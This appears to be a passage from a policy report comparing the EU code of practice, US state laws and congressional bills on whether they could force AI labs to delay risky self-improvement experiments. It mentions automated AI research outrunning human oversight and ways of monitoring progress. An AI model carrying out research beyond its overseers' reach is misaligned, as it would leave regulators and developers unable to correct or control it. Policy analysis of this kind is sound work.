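The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to a legal duty to stop. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Signing is voluntary, but developers can use the code to show that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's main AI law. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover, a far more serious threat to the large labs than a $1 million fine.

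The code requires each signatory to write a safety framework, carry it out and decide whether the risks from its most capable models are acceptable. A signatory may go ahead with developing, selling or using a model only if it finds those risks acceptable. It must also consider whether a model can automate AI research. On paper, a lab that judged a self-improvement experiment unacceptably risky would have to delay it until it had reduced the risk to an acceptable level.

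The lab still sets the criteria for what is acceptable, though the Commission can question them. The AI Act mainly covers models that companies place on the European market and largely exempts research and development before that point, so it is unclear how much the Commission could do about a purely internal model such as Anthropic's Model 2. The Commission can order a company to restrict or withdraw a model from sale, but that would not by itself stop the company's researchers from using it.

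| | Must a lab follow its own framework? | Does it reach internal use? | Could it delay an experiment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **California, SB 53** | Yes, the one it publishes under the law | Yes, through the framework and regular summaries to the state | Only if the framework itself requires a delay |
| **New York, RAISE Act** (2027) | Yes, broadly as in California | Broadly as in California | As in California, with faster reports after an incident |
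| **Illinois, SB 315** (2027) | Yes, with yearly audits from 2028 | Probably, so far as the framework does | An audit could expose a missed delay afterwards |
| **EU code of practice** | Yes, for companies that signed | Yes on paper, less certainly for models never sold in the EU | Yes, if the lab itself finds the risk unacceptable |

For a month-long experiment, reporting dates matter as much as the wording of the rules, because a lab could start just after sending California its quarterly summary and finish before the next one was due.

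### Bills before Congress

No federal law yet requires a lab to do any of this. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three proposals that members of Congress had put forward by early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get outside approval for an advanced model, but only at the point of release.

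Of the proposals in Congress, the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, deals most directly with self-improvement and the danger that automated research might outrun oversight. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they might hear of a risky experiment before it began. It would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, giving executives a financial reason for caution. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

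Enforcing a speed limit on AI progress would require measuring that progress, and the existing measures are crude. Anthropic's index of overall ability placed its Mythos 5.1 model within a range equal to about seven months of progress. A regulator who allowed three months' progress per quarter could not tell from one model's score whether the lab had made three months' progress or six. It might be better for the government to limit things it can count, such as the computing power a lab gives to unsupervised AI research, and have the embedded evaluators check the records. The limit would have to cover internal models, or a lab could comply by releasing less.

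Anthropic has been circulating a weaker bill of its own. Under the version that Politico published in October, the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). A regulator could rarely prove that about an experiment nobody had run yet. The standard is surprisingly high given that Anthropic says it can't safely pause unless others do too, and only the government could make everyone pause. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, but Anthropic promised to rewrite that wording.

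Even the strongest of these bills may come too late for the experiments the labs have already scheduled. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed the draft on January 1, 2027, these measures would start in July 2028, about three months after OpenAI's target date for an automated AI researcher.
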